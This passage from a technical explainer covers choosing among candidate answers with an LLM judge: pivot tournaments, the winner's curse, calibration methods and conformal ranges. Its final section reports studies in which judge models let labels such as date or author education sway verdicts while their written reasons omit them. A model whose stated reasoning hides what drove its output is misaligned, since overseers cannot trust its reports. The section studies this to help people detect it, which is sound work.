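Using three pivots gave 92% of the gain from comparing all pairs, with 36% of the comparisons. The lead over *V1* is half a task, too small to mean much.

The ring balances how often each candidate appears first, but the pivot rounds may not. The published algorithm lists the non-pivot first in each pivot-round pair. If the prompt keeps that order, a judge that favours the first position will give every non-pivot an advantage over the pivots. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which uses the tournament to choose an agent's next action, avoids this by randomising the order in the pivot rounds.

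### What the preference formula measures

The credit for candidate i against candidate j is:

credit = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(i) − R(j))))

R is a candidate's mean score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 1 and the credit always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The credits are better understood as weights that give more to a clear win than to a narrow one. If they were probabilities, a candidate with a perfect score would lose to one with the lowest score 27% of the time.

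Within this range, the formula is nearly linear, with credit close to 0.5 + (R(i) − R(j))/4, so the tournament mostly averages score differences. If each candidate had one fixed score, comparing all pairs would produce the same order as sorting those scores. The comparisons add information only because the judge scores a candidate again alongside each opponent, and its reasoning may cover different points each time.

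Dividing the score difference by a constant T, fitted on labelled pairs, would bring the credits closer to real probabilities. If the higher-scoring candidate is truly better in 80% of pairs with a difference of 0.2, then T = 0.2 / ln 4 ≈ 0.14. Dividing by T can also change the ranking, because a small T makes the tournament behave more like a count of wins.

Dividing by the number of comparisons doesn't correct for the strength of a candidate's opponents, which varies because pivots face everyone while the others face mainly pivots. Suppose the best candidate has a score of 0.9, three have 0.8 and 16 have 0.3, with no noise. If the ring places the best candidate between two of the 0.8s, its average credit is 0.525 and it can fail to become a pivot. It then beats all three pivots but still finishes on 0.525, while the pivots average 0.60 because they also beat the weak candidates. In this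 example, that happens in only about 1.5% of random rings. Checking whether any candidate beat every pivot would catch it without extra comparisons.

### How much of the possible gain selection achieves

No selector can choose a correct answer that isn't among the candidates. The ceiling is therefore the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, and the useful measure is how much of the gap to it selection closes:

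share closed = (selected − no selection) / (ceiling − no selection)

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) applied the pivot tournament to eight other benchmarks, including the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Each model judged its own answers.

| Benchmark and candidates | No selection | Selected | Ceiling | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five GPT-5.5 runs | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
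| SWE-bench Verified, one run from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| LiveCodeBench, five Gemma 4 31B answers | 83.2% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench, five Qwen3-32B answers | 78.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 32% |

The first two rows are Kwok and colleagues' results from July 2026, so they are weak evidence about newer agents. They also test the scores more than the tournament, because the tournament saves few comparisons when there are only three or five candidates. The Terminal-Bench gain is three tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the 76.1% is an average over three models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% alone, so selection added only 1.4 points over always using that model.

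SWE-bench Verified also has serious flaws. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Selection matters most on problems that some runs fail, so the faulty tests probably distort the ceiling and the share closed.

In the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that Tomihari and Ichikawa tested, the tournament improved on the first answer in 11, made no difference in two and did slightly worse in three. It was also slow, taking an average of 169 seconds per problem to select one of five answers that Qwen3-32B had generated in 36 seconds on LiveCodeBench. If every candidate is wrong, selection can't help, and only new candidates can solve the problem. When Tomihari and Ichikawa had Gemma use the judge's criticisms to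 write new answers, it solved 18 of the 117 problems on which all five original answers were wrong.

When most candidates are wrong, selecting with even a fairly accurate judge can be much less accurate than selecting with a perfect one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment that selected from 32 answers to each maths problem and flipped some of a perfect grader's verdicts at random. Accuracy fell from 77.2% with no flips to 53.1% with 10% flipped and 28.7% with 30%. If only two of the 32 answers are right, a grader with a 10% error rate approves on average 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

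### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates whose scores happen to be too high. Suppose every candidate has a true quality of 0.70, and each score comes out as 0.60 or 0.80 with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher of two scores is 0.80 three times out of four, so the winner's score averages 0.75. With four candidates it averages 0.79, and with ten almost exactly 0.80, although the winner's true quality is still 0.70.

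This effect is known as the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its size when true quality and scoring errors both follow normal distributions. Leaving out any error that all candidates share, it is:

overstatement = κ(N) · e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates, e is the standard deviation of the errors, and κ(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If s and e are both 0.10, the winner compares with the average candidate as follows:

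| Candidates | κ(N) | Winner's score above average | True quality above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.177 |

Adding candidates improves the winner but also inflates its score more, because there are more chances for a large positive error. If the errors come only from differences between traces, averaging four traces per candidate halves e. With 16 candidates, this cuts the overstatement from 0.125 to 0.040 and raises the winner's true lead to 0.158. Averaging doesn't remove the judge's bias, so the winner may still be the candidate that the judge overrates most.

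Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related setting, where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept the best of four versions if it beat the original on a small set of test questions. In the first round, the winner's measured gain exceeded its gain on separate questions by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test questions, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option the user picks, so an inflated score does not in itself make the choice worse. But the choice does suffer when some scores are noisier than others, because a candidate with one trace is more likely to come top by luck than an equally good one with 16. Pulling each score towards the average, and the noisier ones further, reduces this advantage from luck.

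The inflation also matters when a user reports the winning score or compares it with a threshold. An answer chosen from 100 candidates may pass a threshold of 0.80 that it would usually fail if the judge scored it again. The user can sample new traces for the winner and use only their average, so that chance errors in the original traces no longer affect the score. If that takes too much compute, the user can instead adjust the winner's confidence interval for the selection, using the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024).

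## Checking calibration and reliability

Comparing a winning score with a threshold makes sense only if the score is well calibrated. Scores can rank candidates well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, so a user should test both ranking and calibration on labelled candidates from the task the judge will perform.

### A test procedure

1. Collect about 100 tasks with eight or so candidates each, produced by the same models that will produce the real candidates. Have people grade them, or a reliable program such as a test suite. Include many close pairs, such as a correct proof and one with a single wrong step.
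2. Divide the tasks into two halves, keeping all the candidates for a task together. Use one half to choose the prompt and fit any calibration, and the other half only for the final test.
3. Measure ranking quality within each task, once for all pairs and once for close pairs.
4. Measure the calibration error and the Brier score.
5. Score every candidate again with new traces, and then with two or three rewordings of the prompt. Record how often the top candidate stays the same.
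6. Run the same tests on the same model when it scores directly, without reasoning.

Close pairs need their own accuracy figure because high accuracy on easy pairs can hide poor accuracy on close ones. If a fifth of the pairs are close, a judge that is right on 60% of these and 95% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 88%. A judge that is right on 70% of the close pairs and 90% of the rest has an overall accuracy of only 86%, but it is better for picking among several strong answers. Human graders disagree most about close pairs, so two people should grade these independently, and the user should leave out pairs on which the two disagree.

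Small differences between judges may be due to chance. With 400 independent pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is 2.3 points. It is larger in practice, because a judge tends to get pairs from the same task right or wrong together. A bootstrap accounts for this if it resamples whole tasks. Each of 1,000 rounds draws 100 tasks at random with replacement and recomputes the difference between the two judges.

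The repeated runs are a baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. If two runs with the same prompt pick the same winner on 90% of tasks, and a reworded prompt lowers this to 70%, the wording matters. If the figure is 70% in both cases, the disagreement comes from variation between traces, and averaging over more of them should help. High agreement does not imply accuracy, since a biased judge can pick the same wrong winner every time.

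The direct scorer belongs in the test of each judge because the effect of reasoning is hard to predict. Kumar and colleagues compared a generic prompt with one that asked LLaVA-Critic-7B to analyse the image and the answer before rating. With the analysis, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.314 to 0.356, and the share of outputs with more than 99% of the probability on one score fell from 51.4% to 25.6%. The two prompts may have differed in other ways too. By contrast, reasoning narrowed the distributions of every judge that Wang and colleagues measured.

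### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If the order is good but the probabilities are wrong, a user can keep the judge and fit a function that converts its scores. Temperature scaling divides the score's log-odds by a constant T:

z = log(s / (1 − s))

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

The user chooses the temperature T that gives the labelled outcomes the highest probability. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence.

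Isotonic regression assumes only that the function never decreases. It starts with the share of correct candidates at each score. Wherever this share falls as the score rises, the method merges the neighbouring scores and gives them their combined share, repeating this until no falls remain.

Suppose a judge gives five different scores to 50 labelled answers, ten answers at each score:

| Judge's score | Correct answers out of ten | After temperature scaling (T = 4.9) | After isotonic regression |
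|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling lowers the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13 but leaves the lowest group's score at 0.52, although only 20% of its answers are correct. Dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, so temperature scaling can't bring this group's score below 0.5. Platt scaling replaces z / T with a·z + b, and the added constant b lets it move scores across 0.5.

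Isotonic regression brings the calibration error to zero only because it is tested on the same 50 answers used to fit it. The error would be higher on new answers, especially with so few labels, so the fitting must exclude the second half of the tasks.

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, as is Platt scaling when a is positive, so neither changes the ranking. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can tie them, and in the example it ties answers that scored 0.70 with answers that scored 0.80. A user can avoid these ties by ranking with the original scores and using the calibrated ones only for thresholds.

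### What calibration repairs

Jiang and colleagues' study of olympiad problems shows how much a threshold can change. Copies of gpt-oss-120b stated an average confidence of 79% but were right 52% of the time. The researchers fitted each calibration on half the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
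| After temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 |

The AUROC rose very slightly after temperature scaling, probably because the researchers fitted a separate T for each half. The calibration error of 0.008 makes the calibration look somewhat better than it is, since the error rose to between 0.028 and 0.047 when they used bins with equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. But the Brier score, which does not depend on bins, also improved.

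Before calibration, 75% of the answers had a stated confidence of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were right. After isotonic regression, 14% met the same threshold, and 91% of those were right. The regression barely changed the order of the answers, so a much higher threshold on the original scale would have selected nearly the same 14%, but calibration shows where to put the threshold. The stricter selection keeps only about a quarter of all the right answers, compared with about 85% before calibration, so whether it is better depends on how harmful errors are.

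These solvers were stating confidence in their own answers, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge, and a low calibration error can be just as misleading. In the experiment where picking Gemma's most confident answer was 11.2 points worse than picking at random, confidence had an AUROC of 0.440, which means wrong answers tended to get slightly higher confidence than right ones. Isotonic regression lowered the calibration error from 0.443 to 0.001, but the resulting scores had an AUROC of only 0.530 and were nearly useless for choosing an answer. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, so it can't reverse a misleading order. It presumably gave almost every answer a probability near 49%, the overall share of right answers.

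### Calibrations that do change the order

Calibration is guaranteed to preserve the order of candidates when one function converts every candidate's final score. Changing the temperature of a whole score distribution before taking its mean, or calibrating each trace's score before averaging, can reorder them. Suppose candidate A's two traces give scores of 0.99 and 0.50, and both of B's give 0.75. B leads 0.750 to 0.745, but if the user first applies T = 2 to each trace's score, A leads 0.70 to 0.63. Averaging first and then calibrating the average preserves the original order.

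Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, measured how calibration affects simple classifiers that label search results. They ranked the decisions by confidence and calculated the average error rate as a user accepts more of them. On a set with two labels, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.013 but left this average error rate at 0.385. On a set with five labels, the rate fell from 0.605 to 0.557. Temperature scaling can reorder the decisions in this case because the top label's probability depends on the logits of all five labels.

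Calibration is sometimes meant to change the order. Tae and Lee found that decisions with the same calibrated confidence could differ greatly in accuracy depending on the label, by 57 points on one yes/no set. Fitting a separate function for each label lowered the average error rate across their tests from 0.278 to 0.227, while fitting a single function for all labels left it unchanged. They ordered decisions by risk of error, which helps in choosing what a person should review but doesn't rank candidates by quality. A lenient judge could have the same problem, because its "yes" at 90% confidence would be less reliable than its "no" at 90%, so calibration is worth checking separately for each verdict.

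### One sentence of the prompt

Rewording the question can change the probabilities far more than it changes the order of the candidates. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) tested this in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* on decision models, which return the probability of an answer without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026 and mainly promised calibrated probabilities.

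The researchers asked two questions about each passage. The strict one was whether it answers the query. The loose one was whether it is relevant, meaning that it answers the query "or contains information that directly addresses it". The table shows NDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) averaged over ten search collections and calibration error averaged over five of them. Kev-27B is an open model built to imitate Jev.

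| | NDCG@10, loose | NDCG@10, strict | Calibration error, loose | Calibration error, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 60.5 | 59.1 | 0.224 | 0.075 |
| Kev-27B | 61.1 | 60.1 | 0.156 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 53.3 | 51.1 | 0.383 | 0.231 |

Jev's calibration error was a third as large with the strict question as with the loose one, but its ranking was slightly worse. The human labels counted a passage as relevant only if it answered the query, while the loose question made "yes" a reasonable answer for some passages that the labels rejected. Adding up the probabilities for a query estimates how many of its passages are relevant, and Jev's estimate was off by an average of 6.3 passages with the strict question and 11.3 with the loose one. Always guessing the median number was off by 8.6, so Jev, which is meant to be calibrated, did worse than this baseline when given the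 loose question.

Users who need thresholds or counts should therefore copy the definition behind the labels into the prompt, while those who need only a ranking can choose whichever wording produces the best one. Dinzinger and colleagues tried only two wordings, on models that did not reason. If a judge does reason, the wording also affects its reasoning trace, so the ranking might be less stable than in their tests.

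Good calibration did not make up for a worse ranking. With the strict question, Kev-4B had a lower calibration error than Prism-4B, a reranker built on the same Qwen model (0.132 against 0.218). But when the researchers kept every passage with a probability of at least 0.5, Prism-4B had the higher F1 score (51.0 against 42.6), which combines the share of kept passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages kept. Better calibration helped when the rankings were about equally good. Kev-27B ranked about as well as a reranker that the researchers trained from the same 27-billion-parameter model, but its F1 score was higher (57.2 against 48.3) because the reranker's probabilities were too low.

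### Why a calibration fails on another task

A calibrated probability depends on the share of good candidates in the data used to fit it, known as the base rate. If good and bad candidates each score as before and only the base rate changes, the correct adjustment is:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If 1% of the candidates were relevant in the calibration data and 25% are relevant in the new task, the base-rate odds rise from 1/99 to 1/3, a factor of 33. A passage with a calibrated probability of 5% should now have a probability of 63%, so applying a threshold of 0.5 to the original 5% would wrongly discard it.

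Dinzinger and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted Platt scaling on MS MARCO queries, which have about one labelled relevant passage each, and tested it on TREC queries, which have many more. At the 0.5 threshold, every reranker's F1 score fell to 8.1 or less, and Prism-4B's fell from 51.0 to 5.7. Scaling left the order of the passages unchanged, but the calibration errors afterwards were all between 0.226 and 0.238. That is hardly better than giving every passage a probability of zero, which would have produced an error of about 0.25 because about a quarter of the labelled test passages were relevant. Temperature scaling did far less damage, since it has no constant to fit to the base rate, but it improved most of the rerankers very little.

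The formula does not help when the new task is harder or defines quality differently. When Jiang and colleagues divided their problems into ten levels of difficulty, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.10 at the easiest level and 0.31 to 0.41 at the five hardest. A function fitted to easy problems would therefore leave much of the overconfidence on hard ones. The remedy is to label some candidates from the new task and refit the function.

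Because of the winner's curse, a calibration fitted on all candidates will usually overstate the chance that a winner is correct. A user who wants to publish a probability for each winner should fit the calibration on past winners.

### Ranges and thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction converts a score into a range that contains the human rating at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The simplest version predicts the ratings of n labelled candidates, sorts the absolute errors, and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 candidates, this is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 points, a new candidate with a predicted rating of 3.5 gets a range from 2.3 to 4.7.

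If the new candidate comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it falls within the range at least 18 times out of 20. This holds however the errors are distributed and however good or bad the judge is, though a bad judge gets wider ranges.

Kumar and colleagues used a more flexible version, in which a small neural network predicts the human rating from the log-probabilities of the judge's five scores. The table shows results for LLaVA-Critic-7B with 90% ranges, which can be at most 4 points wide.

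| Task | Average width | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Captions (Polaris) | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Image aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| Knowledge about images (WIT) | 2.38 | 0.16 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 0.51 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 0.41 |

The order of the tasks was similar for the other two judges, which suggests that the width of the range depends more on the task than on the judge. The narrow ranges for captions also partly reflect cleaner labels, because several people rated each caption, while only one person rated each answer in the other four sets.

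Kumar and colleagues conclude from results like those for charts that judges can rank answers even when their absolute scores are unreliable. But the correlations pool answers to different questions, so they don't show that the judge can rank answers to the same question. Narrow ranges can also be misleading. If people give nearly every answer a 4, the range will be narrow even when the judge's scores carry no information. Users can check for this by computing a range from the human ratings alone and seeing whether the judge's scores make it narrower.

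The 90% rate is an average, and the rate can be much lower for some answers. Over all 14 tasks in the main benchmark, the ranges contained the human rating 90.0% of the time, but only 53.0% of the time for answers people gave the lowest rating. The judge overrated those answers by an average of 1.7 points. Extending the ranges to whole ratings raised the rate for those answers to 88.9%, but then about 69% of all ranges were wider than three points and so covered the entire scale from 1 to 5. Calibrating easy, medium and hard tasks separately worked better than using one calibration for all. It narrowed the average range on easy tasks from 3.55 to 2.96 points and widened it on hard ones from 3.63 to 3.78.

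In a related method, Gu and colleagues used 200 labelled questions to set an acceptance threshold directly. Solvers answered only when the weighted vote of 16 traces was decisive enough to meet it. To keep the expected share of questions answered wrongly below 10%, the method allows at most 19 wrong answers among the 200, rather than 20, to make up for the small sample.

On the hardest maths set, Qwen3-8B got 53.4% of questions right when it answered all of them. With the threshold, it answered 55% of the questions and got 83.2% of those right. About 17% of its answers were wrong, which is consistent with the guarantee because the 10% limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those it declined. A judge that accepts or rejects candidates could use the same method to limit wrong acceptances. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the labelled ones. For declining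 to answer to raise accuracy, right answers must also tend to get higher scores than wrong ones.

### Failures and remedies

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score is too coarse | Several candidates share the top score | Use the mean score, or average more traces |
| Reasoning removes gradation | Scores crowd near 0 and 1, and the direct scorer ranks better | Score before reasoning, or average several traces |
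| The judge separates only easy pairs | High accuracy overall, near 50% on close pairs | Ask narrower questions, compare pairs directly, or use a stronger judge |
| Traces disagree | The winner changes when the same prompt runs again | Sample more traces for the leading candidates |
| The wording matters too much | Results change more between wordings than between repeated runs | Match the question to the labels, or average over wordings |
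| The judge is overconfident | Good AUROC but high calibration error | Fit temperature scaling or isotonic regression on separate tasks |
| The score contains no ranking signal | After calibration, nearly every score equals the base rate | Change the judge or the signal, since calibration can't help |
| Calibration creates ties | Different scores become equal after isotonic regression | Rank by the original scores |
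| The base rate has changed | The average score differs from the share of good candidates in the new task | Adjust the odds, or fit again with new labels |
| Winners are overrated | Fewer winners are correct than their scores imply | Score winners again with new traces, or calibrate on past winners |

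## Whether the written reasoning is the basis of the score

A judge can rank well and be well calibrated even though the reasons it writes have little to do with its scores. Suppose it gives an answer 0.81 and its trace praises the answer's clear structure. A user who passes this explanation on to the answer's author needs to know whether the structure really earned the score. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reports what actually determined the score, and it involves three separate questions:

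- Does the score depend on the trace at all?
- Does the trace mention everything that moved the score?
- Had the judge settled on the score before it wrote the trace?

A score can depend on the reasoning trace even when the trace omits something that influenced the score. For example, a judge might see the label "written by an expert", read the answer less critically, write a lenient trace and then score in line with it. The judge had not settled on the score before writing the trace, but the trace never mentions the label.

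| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the trace | Edit, shorten or swap the trace and compute the score again | Whether the trace omits other influences |
| Completeness | Change a cue, then check whether the score moves and the trace mentions the cue | Whether untested cues matter |
| Early commitment | Read the verdict's probability before the trace is complete, or predict it from activations | Whether a different trace would have changed the score |

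### Editing the trace

With an open model, a user can keep the prompt and the candidate, replace the trace, and recompute the score. The replacement might reverse one of the reasons, stop halfway, or come from the judge's assessment of another candidate. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several such measures in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, including one that asks for the answer before the reasoning is complete.

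The reasons and the conclusion need separate edits, because a stated conclusion can largely determine the verdict's probability (the implicit answer conditioning described earlier). The following invented numbers are for a trace that finds the third step of a proof valid and concludes that the proof is correct.

| Trace | p(yes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| Reason reversed, conclusion kept | 0.95 |
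| Reason kept, conclusion removed | 0.78 |
| Reason reversed, conclusion removed | 0.41 |

Reversing the reason lowers the score by 0.37 once the conclusion is removed, although the first two rows alone suggest that the reason hardly matters. A more natural edit is to reverse the reason, delete everything after it and let the judge finish the trace, because in normal use the conclusion would follow from the changed reason.

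Any edit can also change the score simply because the new text is unlike what the judge usually writes. A control edit of the same length, such as a paraphrase of the same sentence, shows how large this effect is.

Swapping traces between candidates tests how much the judge relies on the candidate itself. If answer B gets A's score whenever it comes with A's trace, the trace determines nearly all of the score. If B's score barely changes, the score depends mostly on the answer. When a second model supplies the score, as when Gemini scored agent runs after reading GPT-5.5's reasoning, the same test would show how much of the score came from that reasoning.

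### Whether the judge decided in advance

Users who average over traces already have some evidence about whether the score is fixed before the reasoning is written. All the traces for a candidate start from the same prompt, so the model's internal state is the same at the start of each one. If p(yes) is 0.98 after one trace and 0.05 after another, the difference must come from the traces, so neither score can have been fixed in advance.

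If a judge gives a score of 0.95 after every trace, that does not show whether the score depends on the written reasoning. The score may have been fixed before the reasoning was written, or every trace may contain the same convincing evidence.

To look more closely, a user can cut a trace at several points, add the phrase that introduces the verdict, and read the probabilities there. These invented results are for two candidates:

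| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(yes) for A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| p(yes) for B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The judge favored accepting B until something in the second quarter of the trace changed its scores, so that is the passage to read. A's scores hardly change, which could mean that the judge committed early or that A is an easy candidate. Inserting a serious objection into A's trace at the 25% mark and letting the judge continue could distinguish these explanations. If the judge still accepts A when the objection is correct, the trace is probably a justification for a decision already made.

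The reranker that labelled each passage before and after reasoning gave the same labels both times, but it may have copied the first label when giving the second. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies when reasoning guides a model's answer and when it only explains an answer the model had already reached, but in models that answer questions rather than rank passages.

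A probe fitted to the judge's activations just before it writes its reasoning can predict the final verdict. High accuracy would not prove that the verdict was already fixed, because a competent judge's initial leaning will often match the verdict it reaches after reasoning. Cases where the probe predicts "yes" but the judge ends with "no" are more informative, since they show that the reasoning can reverse an initial leaning.

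### Labels that judges follow but do not mention

Research on question answering had already shown that models' explanations can leave out an important influence on their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers, and the models' reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that newer reasoning models often followed hints about the answer but seldom mentioned them.

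*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports a similar test with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The models compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday questions with long explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They chose the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. The prompt labelled each text as coming from a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

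GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. The same swap shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. Replacing "unknown source" with "human expert" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, and swapping "human" and "language model" shifted Gemini's choices between stories by 22 points. None of the judges' reasons mentioned any of these labels.

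*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. For stories, the table shows the shifts, in percentage points, towards the text labelled as recent or as the work of an educated author.

| Judge | Shift from date label | Reasons mentioning it | Shift from education label | Reasons mentioning it |
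|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Judges mentioned the label more often on ELI5, but almost entirely because of Qwen and Gemma. Averaged over all six kinds of label, these two mentioned it in about 27% of their reasons, and the other four judges in about 1%. On stories, the average over all judges was 2% or less.

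GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two papers, so they should probably count as one result. The judges are also old, and current models may acknowledge labels more or less often.

The output format in both of these experiments' prompts listed the chosen text before the reason, so the judges probably wrote their reasons after their verdicts. The results therefore show that explanations written after a verdict leave out labels, but a reasoning trace written before the verdict might not.

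The shifts may also understate how often labels changed a verdict. The papers define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculate it as the difference between two selection rates. If 40 pairs flip towards the newer label and 10 flip away from it, the calculated shift is 30, although 50 verdicts changed. This matters most for the gender labels, which shifted choices by at most 6 points for any judge. Some judges may have responded to gender in ways that cancelled out. A net shift of five pairs or fewer out of 100 is also too small to rule out chance, even if every flip went the same way.

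Mentioning a label does not show that it influenced the verdict. Qwen mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its reasons, and swapping the labels produced no net shift in its choices. Yet both papers treat frequent acknowledgement as a sign of a faithful judge, even when the label has little effect. If a label has no effect, an accurate explanation need not mention it, except perhaps to say that the judge ignored it.

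The acknowledgement rate also covers all of a judge's reasons, including those for verdicts that stayed the same. Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its ELI5 reasons, and its choices shifted by 32 points. These two averages don't show whether it mentioned the date when the date changed its choice. A better test would compare the reasons only for pairs where the verdict flipped.

It can be reasonable for a judge to prefer a newer answer to a scientific question over one labeled as written in 1950, which may well be out of date. But if the label influenced the score, written reasoning that mentions only the newer answer's clarity is still incomplete.

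### How a cue changes the ranking but no verdict

Experiments that count changed verdicts miss smaller effects on soft scores. In this invented example, a judge accepts three answers, and only A's prompt changes:

| Answer | Score, no labels | Score, A labelled "expert" | Verdict in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.81 | yes |
| B | 0.74 | 0.74 | yes |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | yes |

The label moves A from last place to first, but a test that looks only at verdicts would find no effect.

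Shifts are easier to compare in size using log-odds. A's log-odds rise by 0.96, from 0.49 to 1.45. The same increase would take another answer's score from 0.40 to 0.64 and change its verdict. The number of changed verdicts therefore depends partly on how many candidates start close to 0.5, as well as on how strongly the judge responds to the label.

For ranking, a user should instead measure the average change in log-odds and how often the top candidate changes. Each score should be averaged over several traces, and the baseline is again repeated runs of the same prompt.

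With an open judge, a user can also find out whether the label acts through the trace. This requires combining each prompt with traces written under the other one. Continuing the invented example:

| | Traces written without the label | Traces written with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the label | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Prompt with the label | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Replacing only the traces raises the score by 0.15, while adding the label only to the prompt at scoring time raises it by 0.04. Most of the effect therefore comes through the traces. This could happen even if no trace mentions the label, because the judge might list fewer faults when told that an expert wrote the answer. The trace would then determine the score, but someone reading it couldn't tell that the label had affected it.

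### Fixing the evidence before scoring

If a judge adjusts its reasons to suit a verdict it already favours, making it record its evidence first might help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a method called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, and supports each note with a quotation or a reference to the text. It gives no scores or verdict.
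2. The notes become fixed. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are combined into a verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither should have been much better. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences. The researchers compared the method with a prompt that asked directly for a verdict and with one that also listed the four criteria. The table gives the range across the five judges.

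| Method | Labels | Ties per 1,000 pairs | Summary 1 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | None | 0 | 460–550 |
| | Original | 0 | 750–1,000 |
| | Swapped | 0 | 750–1,000 |
| Criteria listed | None | 710–840 | 97–206 |
| | Original | 76–215 | 660–920 |
| | Swapped | 71–210 | 645–898 |
| Notes fixed first | None | 824–937 | 34–93 |
| | Original | 825–925 | 39–90 |
| | Swapped | 823–923 | 39–91 |

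Labels had little effect on the verdicts when the judges finalized their notes first. In another test, the judges gave a verdict with swapped labels and then saw the original ones. They changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases with the direct method, but in only 5–22% when they had finalized their notes first.

The labels' effect on the other two methods is less clear. If the judges preferred whichever summary had the language-model label, swapping the labels should have reversed their preference, but they favoured summary 1 both times. The presence of any label may have strengthened a preference for that summary, regardless of what the label said. However, in a separate breakdown in the paper, swapped labels moved direct verdicts 21 to 25 points towards summary 2.

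The ties in this experiment were mostly reasonable. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. But a judge that tied every pair would be unaffected by labels and useless for ranking. Users need to know whether fixing the notes also preserves a correct preference when one candidate is better, and near-identical summaries can't be used to test that.

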